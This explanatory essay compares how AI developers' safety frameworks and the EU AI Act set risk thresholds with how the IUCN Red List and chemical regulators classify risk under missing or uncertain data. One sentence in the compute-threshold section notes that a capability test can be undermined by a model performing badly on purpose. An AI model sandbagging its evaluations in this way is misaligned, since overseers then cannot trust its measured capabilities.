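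To triple the pace of progress, researchers would have to speed up by more than three times, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the earlier steps, Cotra puts the initial requirement at four to nine times. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times once progress has been fast for several months. The calculation is rough, and Cotra says substantially more or less is plausible. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

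#### Two baselines and a cause

To meet Anthropic's threshold, the current pace of progress must be double each of two baselines. One is the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

The choice between these baselines can decide whether the threshold is met. Suppose progress ran at a rate of 1.0 for years, rose to 1.5 for reasons unrelated to AI, and then reached 2.4 as AI took over more of the research. The rate has more than doubled since the early period, but it is only 1.6 times the fastest pace without AI, so the threshold is not met.

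If research was about to slow to half its old pace and AI kept it steady, progress would be twice as fast as without AI. Anthropic says it would not count this doubling, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The policy therefore requires that a continued trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

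#### A measurement of 1.97

In practice, setting the threshold at 2 has left room for disagreement about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic reported a speedup of less than 2. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the company's data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the Risk Report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed by that date.

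In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a yearly gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, a difference no available method can detect. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On the same illustrative baseline, that range corresponds to yearly gains of 17-fold to 729-fold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the estimate as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

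Part of the difficulty is that the policy doesn't specify a standard index of "aggregate capabilities". METR reported results on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A different index could give a different factor. IUCN had a similar problem with a plant's area of occupancy, which is smaller when measured on a finer grid, and eventually fixed the size of the grid squares.

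On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The threshold concerns the pace of a company's research, so a company can meet it even if no particular model does.

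The policy allows for this by including a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. This is reasonable because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmark scores reveal it. The Red List also allows projections, and lists the emperor penguin as Endangered largely because of one. But outsiders can check a projection only as well as they can check the data behind it, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

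The other two companies have set different lines for the same danger. OpenAI's Critical tier begins when, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. In Anthropic's example, progress at five times the baseline would be a gain of 9 to the power of 5, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. A company could therefore be past Anthropic's line but far short of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no multiple.

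### Counting training operations

The European Union sets a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, which anyone with the right records can calculate. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has capabilities that pose a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication) to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 uses a higher figure, 10^26, to define the models it covers.

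A common estimate of the compute used to train a language model is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it is trained on). For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the threshold of 10^25.

Developers plan how much computing power they will use before training begins, because it is expensive. Regulators can therefore learn that a model will cross the threshold before the model exists, which is impossible with a capability test. A developer also cannot lower the count by making the model perform badly on a test. Applying the threshold does not require agreement on what "significantly" means.

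A computing threshold can miss capable models because it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Algorithms improve, so the same ability needs fewer operations each year. If they became three times as efficient annually, as in Anthropic's example, a model trained with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations would match one trained with 10^25 two years earlier, yet fall far below the threshold. Developers can also get more ability from the same amount of training computation by training a small model on the answers of a much stronger one, or by letting a model reason longer about each question after training.

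The count doesn't distinguish between kinds of danger either. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in biological ability if one developer removed the relevant papers from the training data. A specialised model of proteins might be dangerous even if it was trained with far less computing power than a chatbot.

A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as developers use more computing power. If that power triples each year, a developer that trained its largest model with 10^25 operations would use 2.7 × 10^26 three years later. Eventually the threshold includes every leading model and can't show which of them is more dangerous. IUCN chose its thresholds to avoid this problem, so that Critically Endangered wouldn't include nearly every species.

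EU law partly allows for these weaknesses. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. The Commission can also change the threshold. As with the pH rule for eye damage, a high count is a reason to suspect a risk, but a low count doesn't rule one out. Used this way, computing power determines which models should be examined, and their capabilities still have to be assessed separately.

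### Compared with what?

Whether a model helps someone depends on what that person could have done without it. The baseline might be what they could do with a library, a search engine, or every AI model already on the market. The choice of baseline can change whether a model looks dangerous or harmless.

Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The argument has some merit, because if attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one may not protect anybody. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

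But a series of small additions can amount to a large one. Suppose 5 per cent of amateurs could complete some dangerous task without AI, and each of five successive models raises that figure by four percentage points. Each developer can correctly report that its model adds only four points to what was available, but after the fifth model, 25 per cent of amateurs can complete the task. None of the models would have reached a threshold set at a rise of ten points over the best existing tools.

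IUCN avoids a similar drift for hunted and fished species by using their generation length from before the exploitation began. Some AI thresholds are also tied to a fixed date, so a competitor's release doesn't change a model's tier. A footnote to Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold suggests asking what the team could do if the best AI models available were those of 2023. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and its Critical threshold for self-improvement uses the pace of progress in 2024.

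A fixed baseline gets harder to reconstruct over time. Testers who want a comparison group with only 2023 tools must keep newer models away from participants who may have used them for years and learned from them. A fixed baseline also stops measuring any one model's effect once equally capable models are freely available. It shows how much AI as a whole has changed what attackers can do, but it doesn't show what would happen if one company held back its next release.

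Anthropic's policy covers both absolute and marginal risk. The company must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. If industry-wide risk from such systems is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors. If its small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the decision. Marginal risk can therefore affect whether Anthropic releases a model, but not whether the model has crossed a threshold.

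### Capability or expected harm

In 2025, a group convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed defining tiers by expected harm instead. Expected harm is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. If a model created a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people, the expected harm would be 100 deaths a year. A model that created a 1 in 10 chance each year of a cyberattack that killed 1,000 people would have the same expected harm, so it would belong in the same tier.

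Capability thresholds don't allow that comparison. OpenAI's framework, for example, doesn't establish that High in biology is as dangerous as High in cybersecurity. Expected harm also depends on who can use a model, so a model available to 50 vetted laboratories could be in a lower tier than an identical one that anyone can download. Setting tiers by expected harm also makes explicit how much harm the developer is prepared to accept, which words like "catastrophic" tend to hide.

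The probabilities are hard to estimate because no one has records of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate. Suppose experts think the 1 in 10,000 chance could be up to ten times higher or lower. The expected harm would then range from 10 to 1,000 deaths a year. If each tier were ten times as severe as the one below it, this uncertainty would span two tiers.

A tier based on expected harm also depends on safeguards. A developer could move its model into a lower tier by adding a filter and estimating that attackers would rarely get past it. Under a pure capability threshold, the filter doesn't change the tier, so an overconfident estimate distorts the classification less.

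Conservationists have for decades used both rules that measure risk directly and rules that measure proxies for it. The Red List is about the probability of extinction, but assessors can seldom apply criterion E, which measures that probability directly. Criteria A to D concern things assessors can count or map, and are useful only so far as they track the probability of extinction. Capability thresholds are likewise useful only so far as they track expected harm. In 2024, Leonie Koessler and two colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommended that developers use risk estimates to help decide where to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

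Google DeepMind's thresholds mix the two approaches. They describe help to an attacker but require "additional expected harm", so an assessor applying them literally has to measure the help and estimate its consequences.

The case for capability thresholds is strongest when a tester can observe the capability directly, such as a working attack on a specified computer system. It is weaker when the threshold is whether a model could "significantly help" attackers, because the tester must imagine the attackers and guess how they would use the model's advice. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of its automated-research threshold took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add other automated-research thresholds that a model would reach earlier or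 that would be easier to measure.

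## What category does a case get when data are missing?

An assessor can't apply a threshold without data, but someone still has to decide how to treat the species, chemical or AI model in the meantime. Doing nothing often has the same effect as declaring it safe. The Red List labels such species "Data Deficient", and the EU keeps some chemicals off the market until the manufacturer supplies data. AI developers have mostly dealt with the problem one model at a time.

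### Data Deficient

Red List assessors classify a species as Data Deficient when they know too little about its numbers or distribution to judge its extinction risk, even indirectly. This can happen even when the species is otherwise well studied. For example, biologists may know what a fish eats and how it breeds but have no idea how many there are.

Not Evaluated means that nobody has applied the criteria to a species. The 2019 edition of IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* requires an assessor who chooses Data Deficient to consider all five criteria and document why each one cannot be applied. If the assessor skips one, the species stays Not Evaluated. Least Concern, by contrast, means that the assessor had enough evidence to conclude that the species is neither threatened nor close to it.

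IUCN warns users not to treat Data Deficient or Not Evaluated species as if they were safe, but this is hard to prevent. Not Evaluated species don't appear on the Red List website, according to *IUCN Red List*, a page from Greece's environment agency, NECCA. Data Deficient species do appear, but IUCN admits that they are less obvious targets for conservation because the label is not a category of threat, even though their needs might be very great.

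IUCN therefore tries to keep the Data Deficient label rare. Its guidelines acknowledge that the temptation to use the label can be very strong, but tell assessors to do so "only when there is really no alternative". An assessor without population counts can still infer a decline from deforestation, for example. If data cover only part of the range, IUCN suggests trying several plausible assumptions about how well that part represents the rest. If little is known about the distant past, the assessor can measure the decline over a period that spans the recent past and near future. Data Deficient is appropriate when the evidence is so poor that both Least Concern and Critically Endangered remain plausible. IUCN has other rules for evidence that fits a narrower range of categories.

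The guidelines work through the case of a species known only from the place where someone first collected it. Its category depends on what else people know:

- If there is no information about its current status or possible threats, it is Data Deficient.
- If the area is relatively well known and there are no plausible threats, it is Least Concern, unless it meets criterion A, B or C.
- If people have searched that place and a reasonable number of other likely ones, and estimate that there are at most 50 mature individuals, it is Critically Endangered.
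- If searches have never found it again and the area has threats, it may be Critically Endangered with the tag "Possibly Extinct", or Extinct.

There may be hardly any records of the species in any of these cases, but the cases differ in how hard people have looked and what they know about the place. IUCN illustrates this with two birds. One is a hypothetical hummingbird known from a single skin that a collector bought in Bogotá in the 1900s. Nobody knows where in the Andes it came from, so nobody can search for it properly, and it is classed as Data Deficient. The other is an island bird known from two specimens collected in 1851, a sighting in 1905 and a report of three birds in 1972. It may survive in two places popular with birdwatchers, who would probably have seen it if it were at all common. The assessor can therefore safely estimate that fewer than 50 birds remain, which makes the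 species Critically Endangered.

Assessors can also tag a Data Deficient listing to explain why data are missing. One tag is for species like the hummingbird, whose specimens have no reliable record of where they were collected. Another is for cases where a supposed species may be poorly known because it is actually a hybrid or a rare colour form of a common species.

### How many Data Deficient species are threatened?

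*Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency to direct urgent research and monitoring* gives an older count of 16,355 Data Deficient species out of 112,432 assessed, or 15 per cent. NatureServe's *Prioritizing the Reassessment of Data-deficient Species on the IUCN Red List* gives 14 per cent. Akçakaya and colleagues report that the share has been falling for a decade, probably because there are more data and better guidance on when to use the label, so the current share may be slightly lower. At 14 per cent, about 25,000 of the 180,090 species on the Red List in December 2026 would be Data Deficient.

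In *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*, Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning model on 28,363 species whose categories were known, to find features associated with being threatened, such as a small range or heavy human pressure on the habitat. Using the model, they predicted that 56 per cent of 7,699 Data Deficient species were threatened, compared with 28 per cent of the species with enough data. Among Data Deficient amphibians, they predicted that 85 per cent were threatened.

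The model tended to raise false alarms. When Borgelt and colleagues tested it on species with known categories that they had kept out of the training data, only 60 to 67 per cent of those it flagged were threatened. A better test came when IUCN assigned proper categories to 123 species that had been Data Deficient. The model had labelled 94 of them (76 per cent) correctly. It predicted that 63 of the 123 were threatened, and assessors found that 62 of the 123 were, because its false alarms and misses almost cancelled out. If the same error rates applied to all 7,699 species, the share threatened would be about 53 per cent instead of 56. But the 123 were not a random sample. Assessors could classify them because new information had turned up, and the species that are still Data Deficient may differ.

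Estimates for a single group can disagree much more. Borgelt and colleagues predicted that 59 per cent of Data Deficient reptiles were threatened. *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated* (2022) estimated 29 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of the reptiles that assessors had been able to classify. An earlier study of 292 land reptiles, which Borgelt and colleagues cite, found 19 per cent. Data Deficient species do not seem safer, as a group, than the others. But it is uncertain how much worse off they are, and nobody should use a group average to categorise a particular species.

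Some species listed as Data Deficient may now have enough data to be reassessed. NatureServe and several research institutions have developed a way to find the species for which this is probably true, so that assessors can start with those.

### Reporting the unknowns

Anyone who summarises the Red List has to decide how to count the Data Deficient species. Suppose a group of 100 species has 20 that are threatened, 65 that are not and 15 that are Data Deficient. The threatened share is 20 per cent if none of the 15 are threatened and 35 per cent if they all are. Leaving them out gives 20 out of 85, or 23.5 per cent, which amounts to assuming that they are threatened at the same rate as the rest.

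The same choice affects the headline figure for the whole list. The usual 28 per cent comes from dividing the number of threatened species by the number assessed, so it counts every Data Deficient species as not threatened. These are the alternatives, if 14 per cent of the species on the list are Data Deficient:

| Assumption about Data Deficient species | Group of 100 | Whole Red List, December 2026 |
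|---|---|---|
| None are threatened | 20% | 28% |
| Threatened at the same rate as the rest | 23.5% | 33% |
| All are threatened | 35% | 42% |

For groups it has assessed completely, IUCN uses the middle method as its best estimate and the other two as the lower and upper bounds. If Borgelt and colleagues are right that 56 per cent of the unknown species are threatened, even the middle figure is too low, and the share in the group of 100 would be about 28 per cent.

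Giving all three figures takes one extra line and shows readers how much depends on the missing data. Researchers can also check whether the missing data change their conclusions. *A global assessment of the drivers of threatened terrestrial species richness* (2020) repeated its analysis with none, half and all of the Data Deficient species counted as threatened. The results were broadly similar each time, so they are much better supported than if those species had been ignored.

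### Chemicals that nobody has tested

OSHA doesn't require manufacturers to test their chemicals, so US employers and workers can't assume that a chemical without a hazard warning has passed any tests. If there are no data on whether a solvent causes cancer, the manufacturer has no basis for classifying it as a carcinogen, and the label carries no cancer warning. The label of a solvent that had passed several good cancer studies wouldn't carry one either.

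A US law separate from OSHA's classification rule governs the approval of new chemicals. Since 2016, it has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review each new chemical before manufacture begins, and to impose restrictions if the agency has too little information to evaluate the chemical properly. But the original 1976 law let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without testing.

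The EU has a stricter rule, "no data, no market", under its chemicals regulation REACH, which came into force in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply information about its properties, or it may not sell the substance in the EU. Larger tonnages require more information. The company can sometimes use data on a similar substance instead of running a new test, and it may test on vertebrates only as a last resort.

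The EU differs less from the United States in classification itself. CLP, the EU's classification regulation, requires new tests only for physical hazards such as flammability. Most of the new health data come from REACH, which still leaves gaps. Companies don't have to register most substances below one tonne, and even above 1,000 tonnes they have to run a long-term cancer study in animals only in certain cases. A substance can therefore be sold legally in the EU with no cancer warning when nobody has tested whether it causes cancer.

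When a company notifies the EU's chemicals agency of a substance that it has classified for some hazards but not others, it must say whether each missing classification is due to a lack of data, inconclusive data, or conclusive data that did not justify classification. These reasons appear in the agency's public database but not on the product's label.

The EU's approach takes time and money and kills test animals, and a small company may drop a useful product because it can't afford the tests. The American approach costs less at the start but shifts some of the risk to workers and customers, who don't know that the data are missing. It also gives manufacturers a reason to test less, since a test can only add a warning to a label that would otherwise have none.

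### IARC's Group 3

IARC's Group 3 contains agents that its panels have reviewed but cannot classify, about 500 of the more than 1,000 they have evaluated. Like Data Deficient, the group excludes anything that has not been reviewed. IARC states that being in Group 3 does not mean an agent is safe.

Group 3, however, contains some agents that scientists have studied a great deal. In 2016, a panel reviewed more than 1,000 studies of coffee and moved it from Group 2B, for possible carcinogens, to Group 3. A panel did the same with saccharin in 1999. Saccharin had caused bladder tumours in rats, but through a mechanism that the panel did not think applied to people. Group 3 also contains industrial chemicals that researchers have tested only once or twice, or badly.

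IARC used to have a Group 4, for agents that probably do not cause cancer. It contained only caprolactam, a chemical used to make nylon. IARC abolished the group in 2019 and moved caprolactam to Group 3. A panel can now add a sentence describing a Group 3 agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. Readers of the full evaluation will see that sentence, but tables and news stories usually give only the group number, which is the same for a well-studied agent with no convincing evidence of carcinogenicity and for an agent that hardly anyone has studied.

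The Red List has separate categories for species at low risk (Least Concern) and species with too little data to assess (Data Deficient). Biologists can establish that a species is at low risk by counting a large, stable population. It is much harder to show that a substance never causes cancer in anyone.

### A mixture with an unknown ingredient

Chemical regulators have a formula for mixtures that contain an ingredient of unknown toxicity. ReachOnline's *Criteria for classification of mixtures as acutely toxic* gives the EU version, reproduced from the text of CLP.

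Classifiers should first try to estimate the missing lethal dose. They may be able to do so from the ingredient's effects on animals that inhale it, from poisonings in people, or from closely related chemicals. If they know only the ingredient's category, the rules supply a number to use in place of the LD50. For swallowed substances, it is 100 mg/kg for Category 3 and 500 mg/kg for Category 4. Both numbers are nearer the toxic end of their category's range, so vague data lead to a more cautious result.

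Now take a liquid that is 25 per cent a known poison with an estimated LD50 of 100 mg/kg, 30 per cent an ingredient that nobody has tested, and 45 per cent water. When classifiers apply the usual formula for mixtures, they leave out water because they presume that it isn't toxic. If they left out the unknown ingredient too, the calculation would be:

100 ÷ (25 ÷ 100) = 400 mg/kg, which is Category 4

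When more than 10 per cent of the mixture is of unknown toxicity, the classifier must subtract that percentage from the 100:

(100 − 30) ÷ (25 ÷ 100) = 280 mg/kg, which is Category 3

The lower estimate means a more toxic mixture, and the two categories divide at 300. The formula in effect leaves out the unknown ingredient and calculates the toxicity of the other 70 per cent, which amounts to assuming that the unknown part is exactly as toxic as the known part, including its water. The middle row of the Red List table depends on the same kind of assumption because it leaves the Data Deficient species out of the total.

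The correction makes a moderate assumption rather than a worst-case one. If the unknown ingredient had an LD50 of 5 mg/kg, the mixture's estimate would be 16 mg/kg, which is Category 2. If it were as harmless as water, 400 mg/kg would have been right. No formula can determine which is true, so the manufacturer must also state on the label and the safety data sheet that 30 per cent of the mixture consists of ingredients of unknown acute toxicity. This statement is required when such ingredients make up 1 per cent or more of the mixture, so it also covers amounts too small for the correction to apply.

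The 10 per cent cut-off creates a jump. A mixture with an uncorrected estimate of 320 mg/kg is in Category 4 if exactly 10 per cent of it is unknown. At 11 per cent, the corrected estimate is about 285 mg/kg, which puts it in Category 3. The version of the rule on OSHA's website has the inequality reversed, so that the correction applies below 10 per cent. That must be an error, because the estimate would then be corrected only when the gap is small.

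### AI models that nobody has tested

AI developers' frameworks set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold. In practice, developers usually treat an untested model as below every threshold, and they also decide which models to test. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers its frontier models, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and major changes in how it deploys an existing model. It covers minor updates and smaller copies of a model only if they are unexpectedly capable.

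OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had Low and Medium tiers as well as higher ones, but the 2025 version dropped them. If an OpenAI model now has no tier in biology, that alone doesn't show whether the company tested it and found it below High or never ran the tests. A missing hazard warning on a chemical is ambiguous in the same way. For a major release, readers can normally find out which is true from the system card (the developer's published report on the model's testing).

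Some developers use an easily run test to decide when more demanding ones are necessary. Magic, which builds AI for programming, said in its policy that it would introduce a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored above 50 per cent on a public coding benchmark. Until then, it would assume its models were safe enough not to need them. This is reasonable if coding ability develops no later than the dangerous abilities, which is more likely for cyberattacks than for biology.

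Anthropic's 2024 policy, since replaced, had a more detailed rule. A new model needed a full assessment if it had at least four times the effective computing power of the last model assessed, or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. Otherwise it kept the existing tier without a full assessment. If the company assessed a model and could not make a good case that the model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

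The EU's computing threshold sets a default before anyone has tested a model. Regulators presume a systemic risk above the threshold and none below it. The code of practice under the AI Act also lets a developer do less testing on a model that is similar to one it has already assessed, if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that could increase the risk.

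Chemical classifiers have similar shortcuts, known as bridging principles. Under OSHA's rules, a manufacturer can assume that a new batch of a mixture is as toxic as a tested batch, unless there is reason to suspect a significant change. If two tested mixtures of the same ingredients are in one category, a third with concentrations in between belongs there too. These assumptions rest on fairly good knowledge of how toxicity varies with concentration. Nobody knows as much about how a few more weeks of training will change what an AI model can do, so the inference from an old model to a new one is weaker.

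#### No label for insufficient evidence

None of the frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed earlier has a separate tier for models with too little evidence to classify, so companies have to place a partly tested model above or below a threshold. A company might have tested a model's knowledge of biology but not whether it can guide a novice in a laboratory, or might have tested an early version and then trained it further. As with the species known from one hillside, a failure to find something means little unless we know how thoroughly people searched.

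AI developers have sometimes chosen the higher tier when in doubt. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A model that had clearly crossed the threshold would also be listed as High, so a table of tiers wouldn't show the difference. Choosing High does protect the public better than leaving the model unclassified, because High brings safeguards. A Data Deficient label would describe the evidence more accurately but wouldn't bring any safeguards.

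#### How High became the default in cybersecurity

OpenAI went further in December 2025, announcing that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It had been testing models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 solved 27 per cent of them in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, solved 76 per cent in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue.

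This resembles what IUCN asks of an assessor who has no population counts but knows that the species' forest habitat is disappearing. OpenAI had no data on the next model, but it had seen a trend that made waiting unwise. Preparing early also made practical sense because safeguards take time to build. A company that starts only after a model has failed a test must either delay the release or go ahead without them.

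OpenAI acted on the assumption within two months. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a complete cyberattack on its own. One drawback of treating a model this way is that, if it turns out to be less capable, the safeguards may needlessly block legitimate work by security researchers.

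The announcement was a planning assumption for one domain, and OpenAI could drop it without amending its framework. It also went no higher than High, though an untested model might be Critical. That matters because the framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, when the company may have few test results. Nine months after the announcement, OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

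## What happens when the evidence fits more than one category?

Assessors who have data often find that the plausible figures fall on both sides of a threshold. For example, a fish population may have shrunk by 35 per cent, which would make the species Vulnerable, or by 60 per cent, which would make it Endangered. Red List assessors have a written procedure for choosing between the categories. Chemical classifiers rely more on expert judgement, and AI developers have sometimes applied a higher tier's safeguards because they could not rule out that a model belonged in that tier.

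### From uncertain counts to a range of categories

IUCN distinguishes three reasons why a figure may be uncertain. The quantity itself may vary, as when marine turtles mature at different ages in different places. The criteria may use vague terms. The third reason, measurement error, is often the largest source of uncertainty. More data can reduce measurement error but can't clarify vague terms.

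The assessor can enter a best estimate and a range of plausible values instead of a single number. The range may come from a statistical calculation, one expert's opinion or the consensus of a group, and the assessor must explain which. IUCN suggests a 90 per cent confidence interval where there are enough data to calculate one.

Suppose the surveys of the fish gave these figures:

| | Lowest plausible | Best estimate | Highest plausible |
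|---|---|---|---|
| Mature fish three generations ago | 10,000 | 11,000 | 12,500 |
| Mature fish now | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,500 |

The assessor finds the smallest plausible reduction by comparing the lowest earlier count with the highest present one, which gives 1 − 6,500/10,000, or 35 per cent. The largest plausible reduction is 1 − 5,000/12,500, or 60 per cent, and the best estimates give about 45 per cent. If the cause may be continuing, a species qualifies as Vulnerable at a 30 per cent reduction and as Endangered at 50. The best estimate would make the fish Vulnerable, but the full range makes Endangered plausible too.

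The assessor does the same for the other criteria, which can narrow the choice. Suppose that under criterion A a species could be anywhere from Least Concern to Endangered, but it certainly meets criterion C at the Vulnerable level. Since meeting one criterion is enough for a listing, the assessor can rule out everything below Vulnerable, leaving Vulnerable or Endangered.

Uncertainty about a figure often doesn't affect a species' category, because the categories are broad. *Improvements to the Red List Index* gives the example of a species with an estimated range of 500 km². The true figure could be anywhere from 100 to 4,999 km², and the species would still be Endangered under criterion B if it met the other conditions.

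### Choosing one category

IUCN publishes a single category for each species, so when the evidence fits more than one, the assessor has to choose. The choice depends partly on the assessor's attitude to uncertainty. A precautionary assessor lists a species as threatened unless it is highly unlikely to be, while an evidentiary assessor does so only on strong evidence. Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues (2000) warned in *Making consistent IUCN classifications under uncertainty* that such differences could lead to inconsistent classifications. They proposed a way to carry the uncertainty through the existing criteria without changing any threshold.

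Their method uses fuzzy numbers, which record how plausible each value is. For the fish, a reduction of 45 per cent would be fully plausible, and plausibility would fall in a straight line to zero at 35 and 60 per cent, forming a triangle on a graph. If the best estimate is itself a range, such as 43 to 48 per cent, the triangle has a flat top. A computer compares the whole shape with the thresholds and returns one or more categories. IUCN's guidelines have included the method since 2001.

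Two settings then express the assessor's attitude to uncertainty. The first, dispute tolerance, controls how many extreme values the assessor excludes. IUCN recommends a low setting, usually zero, which excludes none. An assessor may still exclude an extreme value that is unrealistic, for instance because it reflects an expert's bias.

The second setting is risk tolerance, which runs from 0 for a fully precautionary attitude to 1 for a fully evidentiary one. IUCN asks for a "precautionary but realistic" attitude and suggests a setting slightly below the midpoint, perhaps between 0.40 and 0.49.

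A simplified calculation shows how much the setting can matter. It treats risk tolerance as a position between the largest plausible reduction and the smallest, and ignores the best estimate, which the full method takes into account:

| Risk tolerance | Reduction used for the fish | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | Endangered |
| 0.40 | 50% | Endangered |
| 0.45 | 48.75% | Vulnerable |
| 0.50 | 47.5% | Vulnerable |
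| 1 | 35% | Vulnerable |

The guidelines also contain a simpler rule. The assessor first excludes extreme or unlikely values, and if the remaining plausible values still span two or more categories, the precautionary approach is to use the higher category. Under this rule the fish is Endangered. As the table shows, the rule can be more cautious than a setting just below the midpoint, so the result can depend on which advice the assessor follows.

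IUCN does not want assessors to reason from the worst case, because this can lead to unrealistically precautionary listings. If an 80 per cent decline counted as plausible just because nobody could disprove it, the fish would be listed as Critically Endangered, and the species with the worst surveys would tend to end up in the highest categories.

Occasionally the plausible categories are not adjacent. A plant might have a small enough range for Endangered and certainly meet one of criterion B's further conditions, while the evidence on a second is unclear. It is Endangered if it meets the second condition and Near Threatened if it doesn't. IUCN tells the assessor to choose the most plausible category and allows Vulnerable as a compromise, although the plant wouldn't qualify as Vulnerable in either case.

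#### Why every species gets the same setting

For the global list, IUCN wants one risk tolerance for all species. It must not depend on a species' ecological or economic importance, its chances of recovery, or the cost of saving it. If assessors used 0.2 for popular mammals and 0.6 for beetles, mammals would look more threatened than beetles with identical data. People can consider cost and importance later, when they decide which species to protect. National authorities that use the same software may choose other settings, because IUCN regards the choice as a matter of values.

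*Overfishing and climate change elevate extinction risk of endemic sharks and rays* (Pollom, Cheok and colleagues, 2024) took a deliberately precautionary attitude in assessing 70 species from the southwest Indian Ocean. Earlier assessors had taken an evidentiary attitude, partly because people doubted that the criteria suited wide-ranging, commercially caught fish. Where monitoring data were missing, the new assessors considered whether known or suspected fishing overlapped with the places and depths where a species lives, and how its life history affected the risk.

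They also tried to ignore what a listing might lead to, such as restrictions on a fishery or more money for research. They classified 13 of the 70 species as threatened and 17 as Data Deficient, so a precautionary attitude didn't mean listing every poorly known shark as threatened.

#### What readers see

The published category doesn't show how uncertain the assessment is. IUCN asks assessors to record their attitude to risk and the range of plausible categories in the accompanying documentation, but a reader who sees only "Endangered" can't tell the fish from one that has certainly declined by 60 per cent. *Using fuzzy intervals to represent measurement error and scientific uncertainty* (1999) argues that reducing the result to one category is unnecessary and may be counterproductive. But a single category is easier to use in a law or a funding rule.

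The method also depends on assessors entering ranges that reflect their real uncertainty. *Uncertainty in classifying endangered species* (2020) reports that assessors did not have to use the part of IUCN's database that handles uncertainty, and that some would rather not think about it. Almost no species has enough data for a statistical interval. When assessors used a related method to judge whether a species had died out, they seemed to enter narrower ranges than was prudent. If the fish's assessor had entered 42 to 48 per cent, the result would have been Vulnerable at every risk tolerance.

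Some researchers have proposed an alternative, Bayesian networks, which combine the probabilities of different possibilities. *IUCN classifications under uncertainty* (2012) says these may have merit, but that assessors would need an explicit and objective way to turn uncertain data into probabilities.

### When a number passes the threshold but doesn't count

A precautionary attitude does not make every kind of evidence acceptable. IUCN ranks evidence from strongest to weakest, with estimated and projected evidence on the same level:

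| Evidence | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Comes directly from well-documented observations | A census of all known adults |
| Estimated | Calculated from observations using stated assumptions | Total adults calculated from counts of singing males |
| Projected | An estimate extended into the future or to other places | A population trend continued into the next decade |
| Inferred | Indirect, but in the same general type of units | A decline worked out from catch statistics |
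| Suspected | In different units, or circumstantial | A decline judged from worsening habitat |

Each criterion has a minimum. If the evidence is weaker than that, the species does not meet the criterion, whatever the number.

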